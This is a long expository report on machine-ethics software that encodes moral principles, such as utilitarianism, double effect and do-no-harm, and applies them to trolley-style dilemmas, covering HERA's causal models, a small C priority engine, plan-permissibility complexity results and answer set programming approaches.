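# Software frameworks that encode ethical principles and apply them to scenarios

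## What an ethical reasoning framework does

An ethical reasoning framework is a program that encodes an ethical principle formally, reads a description of a situation, and computes which of the available actions the principle permits. These frameworks come from machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how machines should behave towards people. Researchers have built several dozen of them since the early 2000s. Some advise health-care workers, some run inside robots and block ethically worse plans, and some are used mainly to find out what a moral theory implies when it is stated precisely enough to run as a program.

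In this report, a scenario is a description of a situation and the actions open to an agent, in a form that a program can process. A principle is a general rule or test that ranks actions or sorts them into permissible, forbidden or obligatory. An encoding is the formal version of a scenario or principle, including the choices somebody made in writing it. The ethical reasoner is the component that applies the encoded principle to the encoded scenario and returns a verdict.

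### Explicit and implicit ethical agents

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, describes four kinds of ethical agent, from weakest to strongest. An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built safety and security into its hardware and code. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right sum and caps daily withdrawals, and an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to many kinds of situation and can resolve conflicts between those principles. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor recommends that the field aim for explicit agents, since full ones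 may never exist and aiming only for implicit ones would be "to be content with too little".

The difference between implicit and explicit may in some cases be only a matter of degree, as Moor (2007) concedes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. A robot with the single instruction "stop if a person is ahead", for example, has something like a rudimentary principle. A fuller set of principles lets a machine give reasons for its verdicts. Moor thinks this matters for testing because people disagree about ethics, so a match between a machine's verdicts and some person's proves little. He would rather judge the machine by the justifications it can offer.

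The usual labels for how a machine gets its principles are top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and they come from *Artificial morality* (2005) by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach. In a top-down design, people translate a theory or a code of conduct into rules or formulas. The system behaves predictably, but the translation can lose or distort the theory's meaning. A bottom-up design learns from labelled cases or from rewards, and it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training. A hybrid combines the two, for instance by fixing a list of duties in advance and learning from examples how to weigh them. Some systems are hard to classify. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, asks in her slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* (2021) how to classify a system whose designers wrote the reward function from a theory and then let the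 machine learn how to earn the reward.

### The theories that recur

Utilitarianism judges actions by their effect on overall well-being. Act utilitarianism applies this test to each action, while rule utilitarianism applies it to rules and judges an action by whether it follows the best ones. Nearly all the consequentialist programs that Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* use the act version, which is easier to code. An early example is Jeremy, a 2004 program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, named after Jeremy Bentham. For every person an action affects, Jeremy multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (from 2 to −2) by its duration and its probability. It adds up the products and selects the action with the highest total as the right one. The arithmetic is trivial, but the numbers are hard to get,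 and the consequences of an action have no obvious end.

Deontology judges actions by rules or duties, regardless of their overall consequences. Rules can conflict and grow longer with every exception, which makes them harder to program than they look. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative tests a maxim, the policy behind an action, by whether the person acting could at the same time will everyone to follow it. A false promise made to get a loan fails this test, because if everybody made such promises, nobody would believe them. A second version of the imperative forbids treating people merely as means. Kantians also consider the agent's intention. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but, being misinformed himself, tells her the truth. On this view he still acted wrongly, and a program that records only outcomes would not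 detect the wrong.

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, held that there are several basic duties, among them keeping promises and not harming others. Each is a prima facie duty, which means it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross gave no procedure for telling which duty is stronger, so anyone who programs his theory must supply one. The Andersons' MedEthEx and GenEth, for example, learn theirs from ethicists' verdicts on cases.

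The principle of double effect covers actions that have both a good and a bad effect. In its traditional form it has four conditions:

- The action is not wrong in itself.
- The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one, though the agent may foresee it.
- The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
- The good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one.

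Programmers sometimes encode the principle of double effect with fewer conditions. In one of her examples, Dennis uses only two, requiring that the net balance of consequences be positive and that the agent intend no negative consequence. This can give the same verdicts as the full list, because a person who uses a harm as a means normally intends it, but only if whoever encodes the scenario marks that harm as intended. Two programs labelled "double effect" can therefore give different verdicts on the same case.

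### The trolley cases

The standard test for all of these theories is the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers on the track ahead unless the driver steers it onto a branch, where it will kill one. In a later version, a bystander controls the switch instead of the driver. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push another spectator off a bridge onto the tracks. Allen, Wallach and Smit open *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) with these cases and ask, half seriously, whether driverless metros will make such cases one of the field's first practical problems.

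Many people who would throw the switch would not push the man, although both cases offer a choice between one death and five. An act utilitarian who counts only deaths has to act in both cases, while a flat rule against killing forbids acting in either. Double effect distinguishes the two. At the switch, the lone worker's death does not help save the five, who would be just as safe if the branch were empty. On the bridge, the man's body stops the trolley, so his death (or at least the impact that kills him) is the means of saving the five.

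A scenario that lists only each action and the resulting number of deaths gives an act utilitarian enough information to choose, but it makes the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem identical. To distinguish them, the encoding must also record what causes what and what the agent intends. Frameworks differ largely in how much of this information their scenario formats can hold.

### From scenario to verdict

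Most frameworks follow the same sequence. Somebody encodes the scenario, somebody (often the same person) encodes the principle, the reasoner applies the one to the other, and out comes a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. Dennis gives the central step a compact definition. An ethical reasoner is a function

ER : (L × EE × A) → P(A)

where L is a language for describing situations, EE is the set of ethical encodings, A is the set of actions, and P(A) is the set of all subsets of A. In other words, the reasoner takes a situation, an encoded principle and the actions on offer, and returns some selection of those actions. The selection may contain several actions, when the principle leaves a choice, or none.

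An advantage of this arrangement is that people can inspect and replace the ethical content in one place. Dennis points out that stakeholders could, in theory, approve the encoding as a fair statement of their values. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a similar separation between the facts of a situation, which they call circumstantial dicta, and the moral objectives, which they call ethical prescripts. Their example is a self-driving car that must minimise human casualties, physical damage and interference with its present course, in that order of priority. If three pedestrians stand on the present route and two on the alternative, the car swerves to reduce casualties. Upreti and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, since swerving kills two people whom the car would otherwise have missed. They then suppose the car also has information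 that some of the pedestrians are children, or that one is an exceptionally skilled doctor. Whether such facts should count is a moral question, which a designer can answer without noticing by including or omitting a field for age in the scenario format.

Most of the human labour also goes into the encoding. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly 35% of the systems explained their output and only 27% processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the input by hand. A framework can look very capable when its author has already reduced the scenario to the few facts that matter. Picking those facts out of an ordinary situation takes common sense, and Moor considered computers' lack of it probably the most serious objection to the whole project.

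### A small engine in C

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a nearly minimal example of this sequence, an ethical reasoner written in plain C without a theorem prover or a machine-learning library. Drechsler and Plump intend it to be part of a method for training language models in which checks on explicit ethical properties generate examples and feedback from the start. The training method is still a proposal, but the reasoner exists, and the paper takes it through five examples.

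The scenario format is a list of true-or-false statements about each candidate action, such as "deliberate lie" or "endanger human life". The principle is a table of properties. Each property has a priority, a flag that marks it as hard or not, and a small function that checks whether an action violates it. The printed program has six:

| Property | Priority | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | no |
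| Avoid serious harm | 90 | no |
| Non-discrimination | 80 | yes |
| Respect autonomy | 70 | no |
| Truthfulness | 50 | no |
| Privacy | 40 | no |

To compare two actions, the engine first checks the hard properties. If only one action violates a hard property, the engine prefers the other. Otherwise, it counts how many properties each action violates at each priority level, starting from the top, and prefers the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. If they never differ, the function returns zero, which Drechsler and Plump call underdetermination. They want the program to report such a tie and pass it to a person, because an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of certainty.

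In the first example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Action A is to tell the truth, which endangers a life. Action B is to give false information, which violates truthfulness. Neither action discriminates, so both pass the hard check. At priority 100, A has one violation and B has none, so the engine chooses B without reaching priority 50, where the lie would have counted against B. The exception for lying to save a life follows from the order of two properties that do not mention each other, without anyone having written a rule for it. The explanation can still record that B violated truthfulness.

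The priorities only give an order. A priority of 100 isn't twice as weighty as one of 50, and no number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a single higher-priority one. The framework therefore prefers an action that causes serious harm, overrides somebody's autonomy, lies and exposes private data to one whose only fault is that it endangers a life. Drechsler and Plump admit that a total order may be too rigid, and the hard flag is even more rigid. Allen and colleagues had already distinguished in 2006 between hard constraints, which a system must never violate, and soft ones, which may be stretched. They matched these to the ethicists' absolute and prima facie duties. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the flag with a mild case, a discriminatory action that would spare somebody a minor inconvenience. But the hard check runs before any priority is considered, so under this table, the framework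 rejects an action that uses a discriminatory criterion even when it is the only way to save someone's life.

In the switch case, the result depends on how the encoder fills in the true-or-false statements. Both options endanger human life, so they tie at 100. The statement doesn't record a number, so five deaths count the same as one. The statement at 90 is about whether an action causes serious harm. If the encoder thinks that letting the trolley run on also causes harm, the options tie again, and the engine reports that it cannot decide. If the encoder thinks that only throwing the switch causes harm, the engine selects doing nothing, and five people die. The engine has worked correctly both times. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the general point with an assistant that steers its user by misleading emotional pressure. The engine will reject this, provided that something else has already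 classified the pressure as manipulation. Their guarantee is relative to the description, as a proof about a computer chip is relative to the model of the chip.

### What researchers had built by 2020

The first programs worked from cases. Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren's Truth-Teller, from the mid-1990s, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren's SIROCCO (2003) retrieved relevant passages of the professional code and similar past cases for new problems in engineering ethics. Two companion programs, Jeremy and W.D., followed in 2004; W.D. scored actions by a weighted sum of Ross's duties. The papers from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's symposium on machine ethics (AAAI, 2005) included a proposal for ethical robots based on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia modelled ethical rules in answer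 set programming, a form of logic programming, and Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to suppress unlawful lethal force by military robots. GenEth appeared in 2014, and HERA, a software library that checks several principles against one causal model, appeared in 2017.

Tolmeijer and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and philosophers at the University of Zurich, went through this literature systematically. They searched eight databases, followed up references, and kept 49 papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory in each. Their classification comes to fifty entries, because the 2004 paper on Jeremy and W.D. appears under two headings:

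| Type of theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Particularist (judging case by case, without general principles) | 2 |
| Virtue ethics alone | 0 |
| Hybrid of two or more types | 12 |
| Configurable by the user | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

The absence of virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, is not very surprising, because a machine's character is hard to define and even harder to compute with. In the hybrids with a fixed hierarchy, rules usually took priority over utility. Most designs were top-down, and only about a tenth relied purely on learning.

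More than half of the papers had either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios whose results looked reasonable. About half of the rest used tests, and the other half used formal proofs. Few papers had publicly available code. There were no benchmarks and no agreement on what the correct output would be.

This is partly due to carelessness, but testing is also difficult because it requires something to compare the machine's verdicts with. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider public opinion, which varies between cultures and has at times accepted slavery; the verdicts of ethicists, who disagree; and the law, which does not forbid most lies. A proof avoids the comparison, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, which somebody still has to choose. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend collecting typical cases from one domain at a time, with answers that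 its experts accept, because dilemmas like the trolley problem are rare, and experts and the public largely agree on what decent behaviour is in many ordinary domains.

The Zurich survey was still the field's only systematic review when *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) appeared. Zhong, Song and colleagues published a newer overview in *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025). The newest systems in the Zurich sample date from 2018, so its figures describe machine ethics before people could describe a scenario to a large language model in plain English.

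## HERA: several principles checked against one causal model

HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents, is a software library that checks one description of a situation against several moral principles. Its scenario format records causes and intentions as well as outcomes, so it can distinguish the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel, computer scientists at the University of Freiburg, and Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark offered it to robot builders in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017).

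Most other systems of the time either labelled particular actions as forbidden or maximised utility. Lindner and colleagues wanted a robot to use several principles without first settling which is correct. If a plan satisfies several principles, more people are likely to accept it, and if the principles disagree, the robot can pause and ask somebody. Their prototype robot, Immanuel, explains its verdicts aloud.

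### The causal agency model

A scenario in HERA is a causal agency model, which is a tuple (A, C, F, I, u, W):

- A is the set of action variables, one for each thing the agent could do. Refraining from action has a variable of its own.
- C is the set of consequence variables, such as "the one worker dies".
- F is a set of structural equations, one for each consequence. An equation fixes whether the consequence occurs, given the actions and the other consequences.
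- I lists, for each action, what the agent intends in performing it.
- u gives whole-number utilities to actions, consequences and the absence of consequences. Bad things get negative numbers and good things positive ones.
- W is the set of options. Each option makes exactly one action true.

Every variable is either true or false. The equation c3 := a0 ∧ ¬c1, for example, means that c3 happens if the agent performs a0 and c1 does not happen. The equations may not be circular, so once the agent has chosen an option, the program can work out all the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on the action. In the model, an agent always intends the action itself, cannot intend both a thing and its opposite, and can intend only consequences that the action influences.

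The format is a simplified version of the causal models developed by Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern, and it takes from them the idea of an intervention. To intervene on a variable is to force it to be true or false, ignore its own equation, and recompute everything that depends on it. M{¬y} is the model M after an intervention that makes y false. HERA uses interventions to define causes. If the agent chooses option w in model M, then y is a but-for cause of φ, written y ⇝ φ, if and only if

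M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ  and  M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

where ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the situation on the left. The first half requires that y and φ both actually happened. The second requires that without y, φ would not have happened. The things of which an action is a but-for cause are its direct consequences, even if they come at the end of a long chain.

### The principles as formulas

HERA writes each principle as a logical formula about such a model. To judge an action, the program tests whether the formula is true.

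The utilitarian principle permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility:

u(consequences of this option) ≥ u(consequences of every other option)

The total includes things that fail to happen, so a death averted can add to it. Causes and intentions play no part.

The Pareto principle is also based only on consequences, but it doesn't add them up. One option dominates another if it has all of the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. The principle permits every option that no alternative dominates.

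Two simpler principles appear as formulas in a 2019 article by Lindner and his Freiburg colleague Katrin Möllney. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, state the deontological principle as ¬Bad(a): the action must not have negative utility in itself. The do-no-harm principle requires, for every consequence c,

Bad(c) → ¬Causes(a, c)

Bad things may happen, on this principle, so long as the action is not a but-for cause of any of them.

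The principle of double effect needs the whole model. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the direct consequences of an action a. The action is permissible if all five of these conditions hold:

1. u(a) ≥ 0. The action is good or neutral in itself.
2. If the agent intends cᵢ, then u(cᵢ) ≥ 0. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. For some cᵢ, the agent intends cᵢ and u(cᵢ) > 0. The agent intends something good.
4. There are no cᵢ and cⱼ such that cᵢ ⇝ cⱼ, u(cᵢ) < 0 and u(cⱼ) > 0. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
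5. u(c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) > 0. The good outweighs the bad.

The traditional version requires a proportionate reason, which condition 5 formalizes as a sum that must be positive. The condition doesn't compare the action with its alternatives, so an action that saves two people and kills one as a side effect passes even if the agent could have saved both without hurting anybody.

### The switch

Let a1 be throwing the switch and a2 refraining, c1 the death of the one worker on the branch, and c2 the deaths of the five on the main track. Lindner and colleagues use two equations:

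c1 := a1
c2 := ¬a1

Each death has a utility of −1, so u(c1) = −1 and u(c2) = −5. Survival has the opposite values, u(¬c1) = 1 and u(¬c2) = 5, and the actions are neutral. The bystander who throws the switch intends to throw it and to save the five, so I(a1) = {a1, ¬c2}.

If the bystander throws the switch, c1 is true and c2 is false, for a total of −1 + 5 = 4. If the bystander refrains, the total is 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. The Pareto principle permits both, because under each option somebody dies who would live under the other. Do-no-harm forbids throwing the switch because the one worker lives if a1 is forced to be false, which makes a1 a but-for cause of his death.

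Double effect permits throwing. The action is neutral (condition 1), and the bystander intends only the throw and the rescue, which is good (conditions 2 and 3). For condition 4, the program checks whether the one death is a means to the rescue by forcing c1 to be false and recomputing c2. Since c2 depends only on a1, which is still true, the five survive anyway and the death is not a means. Condition 5 is met because the utilities sum to −1 + 5 = 4.

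That last sum counts the rescue, ¬c2, as a direct consequence, although it consists in something not happening. The sum also depends on survival having positive utility. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) use the same model and consider setting the utility of survival to 0, because the workers are already alive and gain nothing. They remark that this would not change their findings, which is true of the two principles they examine, the utilitarian and the Pareto. It would reverse the verdict under double effect, because the bystander would no longer intend anything of positive value and the sum in condition 5 would be −1.

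The variable for refraining, a2, appears in no equation, so forcing it to be false changes nothing. Refraining therefore never causes anything in HERA, and the do-no-harm principle always permits it. By the same test, though, ¬a1 ("the bystander does not throw the switch") is a but-for cause of the five deaths. HERA's distinction between doing harm and allowing it therefore depends on evaluating a2 rather than ¬a1.

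Lindner and colleagues are inconsistent about whether double effect applies to refraining. Their table of results marks the principle "not applicable" to refraining in every dilemma, and one passage explains that refraining has no direct consequences to evaluate. A few paragraphs later, they write that double effect permits refraining from throwing the switch and from lying. Taken literally, however, the formula forbids refraining in every case. Without direct consequences, the agent intends no good one, so condition 3 fails, and condition 5 fails because it requires 0 to be greater than 0. An agent that also may not act would then have no permissible option.

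### The footbridge

To turn the switch into the footbridge, the encoder only has to change the second equation. Let a1 now be pushing the man off the bridge, c1 his death on the track and c2 the deaths of the five workers:

c1 := a1
c2 := ¬c1

The five die unless the man dies. The utilities and intentions can stay the same as in the switch case. The outcomes are also the same, with pushing scoring 4 and refraining −4, so the utilitarian and Pareto verdicts do not change.

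Condition 4 of double effect now fails, so the principle forbids the push, although all the other conditions still hold. With c1 forced to be false, the equation for c2 makes c2 true, and the five die. The man's death is therefore a but-for cause of the rescue (c1 ⇝ ¬c2). Because u(c1) is negative and u(¬c2) is positive, this causal link violates the condition.

This works because c1 stands for a single event, in which the man lands on the track and dies. An encoder could reasonably split it into two, with c0 for the man's body landing on the track:

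c0 := a1
c1 := c0
c2 := ¬c0

If the program now forces c1 to be false, the body is still on the track, and the trolley still stops. The death is no longer a means to anything, and the landing is a means with no negative utility, so double effect permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, an old objection to double effect that one can always describe the intended means so narrowly that the harm falls outside it. To restore the ban, the encoder has to give the landing a negative utility or make pushing people bad in itself. Philosophers also use causal models. Rothfus's *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (2024) starts from the complaint that consequentialists neglect the causal structure of trolley cases.

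### The boat and the lie

In the boat dilemma, an overloaded boat with four people aboard is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, the other three will live. Let a1 be throwing him overboard, c1 the sinking of the boat, c2 his death and c3 the deaths of the other three:

c1 := ¬a1
c2 := a1 ∨ c1
c3 := c1

He dies whether the crew throw him out or the boat goes down. His death has a utility of −1 and the deaths of the other three have a combined utility of −3, with the opposite values for survival. Throwing him out scores −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining scores −1 − 3 = −4. This time the Pareto principle forbids refraining, as the utilitarian principle does, because throwing him out leaves three people better off and nobody worse off.

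Double effect also permits the throw, and Lindner and colleagues' explanation shows a weakness in their definition of a cause. If the program forces a1 to be false, the boat sinks and the man drowns anyway, so throwing him into the sea is not a but-for cause of his drowning. His death therefore does not count as a direct consequence of what the crew did, and the conditions of double effect do not cover it.

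A better definition of causation would not change this verdict. No equation makes the boat's staying afloat depend on the man's death, so condition 4 would still hold, and the sum in condition 5 would still be positive. HERA's definition causes a bigger problem under do-no-harm, which is meant to forbid causing any harm. The principle permits the crew to throw a man into the sea because, by HERA's test, they do him no harm. It would also permit someone to poison a person's drink if somebody else had already put a lethal dose in it.

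Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation for such cases, but Lindner and colleagues mention them only in a footnote, as irrelevant to their paper's purposes. Berreby and Bourgne, who work in answer set programming, distinguish whether the outcome would have held without the act from whether anybody could have avoided it. In HERA, someone encoding the case can avoid the difficulty by treating "drowns because the crew threw him out" and "drowns with the boat" as different consequences. Do-no-harm then forbids the throw, but the Pareto principle no longer forbids refraining, since the throw now has a bad consequence that refraining lacks.

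In the third dilemma, a care robot cannot get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, and it works. Lying (a1) gives him a false belief (c1), which motivates him (c2), so he exercises (c3) and is healthy (c4):

c1 := a1, c2 := c1, c3 := c2, c4 := c3

The false belief has a utility of −1, health +5 and ill health −5, and the robot intends only Mr Smith's health. The utilitarian principle requires the lie. The Pareto principle permits both options, because each is better in one respect. Double effect forbids the lie under condition 4, because Mr Smith would not become healthy without the false belief, so something bad is a means to something good. Lindner and colleagues also consider a model in which lying itself has a utility of −1 and the false belief is neutral. Double effect then forbids the lie under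 condition 1 instead, so the robot would give a different reason for the same verdict.

The table below gives the verdicts on acting. Lindner and colleagues report the utilitarian, Pareto and double-effect results for the switch, the boat and the lie; the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Principle | Throw the switch | Push the man | Throw the man overboard | Lie to Mr Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
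| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Kuhnert and colleagues used these models to predict that people would find the boat dilemma easier than the switch dilemma, because the utilitarian and Pareto principles agree about refraining in the boat but disagree at the switch. They also used a dilemma with the same equations as the switch, in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. Sixty people recruited online saw the dilemmas in pairs and picked the harder one in each pair. They split evenly between the switch and the pregnancy, but 44 found the switch harder than the boat and 38 found the pregnancy harder than the boat. Kuhnert and colleagues report both differences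 from the boat as significant, though an exact two-sided test on the 38 to 22 split gives a p-value of about 0.052. The boat was also the only dilemma of its type in the experiment, so it may have seemed easier for some reason other than its causal structure.

### Reasons for a verdict

An early version of HERA could report which conditions of a principle an action had violated. Lindner and Möllney wanted it to extract proper reasons from the formulas, and they distinguish three kinds. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that settles the verdict. A necessary reason is a smallest condition whose failure would reverse the verdict. The third kind is a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one.

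Their example is a trolley case with one person on each track, judged by the do-no-harm principle. The sufficient reason why the bystander may not pull the lever is that person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Both halves are also necessary, so HERA can give either one alone as a reason of the third kind. Lindner and Möllney find such reasons short and to the point, but sometimes there are none. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary.

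Lindner and Möllney admit that the method is too slow for real-time use, because the program lists every minimal reason and the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. It very quickly explains the do-no-harm verdict on refraining, but an explanation under double effect takes several minutes on a desktop computer, even for this small case. They also doubt that such reasons are always the right kind, and cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital, where "I visit you because doing so does not cause harm" would be a poor reason to give the friend.

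### Uncertainty about what is good

So far the encoder has supplied the utilities. HERA can also represent a robot that is unsure of them, using a set of causal agency models, each with a probability. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with the "cake or death" problem, which they take from Stuart Armstrong. A robot can either bake three people a cake or kill them, and it does not know which is good.

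There are four models, one for each combination of values. A cake is worth +1 or −1, and three deaths are worth +3 or −3. The robot starts by giving each model a probability of 0.25, then watches people praise and condemn things. Lindner and colleagues stipulate that the robot observes praise for something with probability 0.8 if the thing is good and 0.2 if it is not, and the reverse for condemnation. After each observation, the robot multiplies each model's probability by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

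| Model | At the start | After praise for a cake | After condemnation of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cake good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only death good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot's confidence that an action is permissible is the sum of the probabilities of the models in which a given principle permits it. Double effect permits baking only if cake is good, so the praise raises the robot's confidence in baking from 0.5 to 0.8. A utilitarian, however, should bake if deaths are bad and kill if deaths are good, whatever the value of cake, because the deaths weigh more. Under the utilitarian principle, confidence in baking therefore stays at 0.5 after the praise and rises to 0.8 only when the robot sees somebody condemn a death. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find the praise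 less informative than the condemnation.

The Pareto principle gives a final confidence of 0.96 in baking and 0.36 in killing. The confidence in killing is this high because the principle has no way to weigh different consequences against each other. When the cake and the deaths are both bad, it still permits the robot to kill three people to avoid baking the cake.

In this scheme the robot learns what is good from what people praise. If the people around it praised killing, the same calculation would make it more confident that killing is permissible. The scheme also covers only utilities, so people still have to write the equations and intentions by hand, which Lindner and colleagues list among their main limitations. Another is that the models do not represent the people affected, so HERA cannot determine whether a person who is harmed also benefits. A later, separate "Kantian" format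 lists those people.

### From single acts to plans

Robots usually carry out sequences of actions, and judging each step separately can give bad results. A utilitarian test applied to each step would forbid any action that temporarily lowers utility, even one needed for a much larger gain later. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) therefore restate the principles for whole plans in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*. *Felix Lindner Publications* also lists a 2020 journal article on the same questions, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*.

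They use a standard planning formalism. A state assigns a value to each of several variables, such as the position of the lever. Actions have preconditions and effects, and some events happen by themselves at fixed times. In the switch case, the lever starts on the right. The bystander may pull it at time 0, the trolley enters one of the tracks at time 1, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there. The agent has a goal, here that the five survive, and this replaces the list of intentions. Actions and facts have utilities, and the value of a plan is the total utility of its final state. The principles become:

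- **Deontological:** no action in the plan is bad in itself.
- **Utilitarian:** no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
- **Do-no-harm:** if a bad fact holds at the end, it would still hold if the agent left out any subset of the actions.
- **Asimovian:** if a bad fact holds at the end, no other plan could have avoided it. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids harm through inaction.
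- **Do-no-instrumental-harm:** no bad fact at the end is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if removing it from the effects of some of the actions would make the plan miss the goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has positive utility.

The do-no-harm test has to consider subsets of a plan's actions because two actions can each be enough to cause the same harm. If the plan is to poison a man and then shoot him, leaving out either action alone would not save him, but leaving out both would. The test therefore detects a harm that HERA's original but-for test would miss. The crew of the boat still pass the test because the second cause in their case is the sinking, which is not part of their plan.

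Lindner and colleagues apply the principles to the switch and the footbridge, and prove how hard it is to check a given plan against each one:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Complexity of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permitted | forbidden | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm | forbidden | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
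| Double effect | permitted | forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | forbidden | forbidden | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check is easy because the program only has to look up the utility of each action in the plan. For the co-NP-complete principles, it is easy to confirm that a plan is impermissible given the right subset of actions or effects, but finding that subset may take a long search. A plan of 20 actions has over a million subsets. Lindner and colleagues prove the hardness of do-no-harm by translating a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a plan. The plan contains an action for each variable, and leaving out the action makes the variable false. The agent can avoid the harm exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Computer scientists believe that any method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

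PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and probably harder. To show that a plan is permissible under the utilitarian principle, the program has to show that no other plan could reach a better state, which is as hard as planning. The Asimovian principle also requires searching all the alternatives. These are worst-case results for checking an existing plan, and a trolley case with two options is trivial under any of the principles. In *Moral Planning*, a student project at Freiburg, Benninger (2018) tried out ways of generating plans that satisfy do-no-harm.

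The footbridge verdict again depends partly on the encoding. Lindner and colleagues give pushing a utility of −1, so the push fails double effect both because the action is bad and because the man's death is a means. They also represent the man's position and his death as a single fact, "dead on track", which avoids the problem of closeness. Pulling the lever has a utility of 0. Lindner and Möllney note that deontology forbids pulling the lever according to many textbooks, and that an encoder who regards it as killing could get this result by treating the action itself as bad.

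Lindner later worked on this problem of description. *Terminological reasoning about actions in action plans*, a program based on an approach he presented in 2020, takes a plan and a set of definitions and lists the types of action each step counts as. If "kill" means causing a death and "rescue" means causing someone to survive, the program classifies pulling the lever as a killing, a rescue and a pull. A deontological reasoner may permit the act under one of these descriptions and forbid it under another.

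### The software today

HERA is still available, but its development seems to have stopped. The University of Edinburgh's teaching slides, *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, direct students to a GitHub repository called "ethics" and list Python and Prolog versions. A Python toolbox of the same name had dozens of releases from April 2017, and the latest listed on piwheels' *ethics* page is version 0.22.3, from 4 October 2019. The Prolog program for evaluating plans was last updated on 2 January 2021, according to GitHub's *HERA tool for ethical evaluation and explanation of action plans*. Also in 2021, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built HERA into a larger agent program called Juno in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Lindner, who had moved to Ulm in 2019 as a junior professor, died on 23 April 2023 after a long illness, according to Ulm University's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix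 Lindner✝*.

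## Answer set programming: separate models of events, causes, the good and the right

In HERA, the encoder writes equations that link an action to its outcomes. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) instead have the encoder describe what each event needs in order to happen and what it changes. A program then simulates the scenario and works out what caused what before any moral rules apply. They keep the facts and the ethics separate because they thought earlier logic programs had mixed them up.

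### The dispute with Pereira and Saptawijaya

Their main target was a set of programs for six trolley cases. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007), in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote these for a system named ACORDA. Each program lists the possible decisions, derives the consequences of each, rejects any that involve an intentional killing, and prefers whichever of the rest costs the fewest lives. With the variables spelled out, the lines below give the endings of two stories. The upper one comes from the switch case and the lower one from the footbridge:

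```
end(save_men, ni_kill(Deaths)) <- redirect_train, kill(Deaths).
end(save_men, i_kill(Deaths))  <- human(Someone), stop_train(Someone),
                                  kill(Deaths).
```

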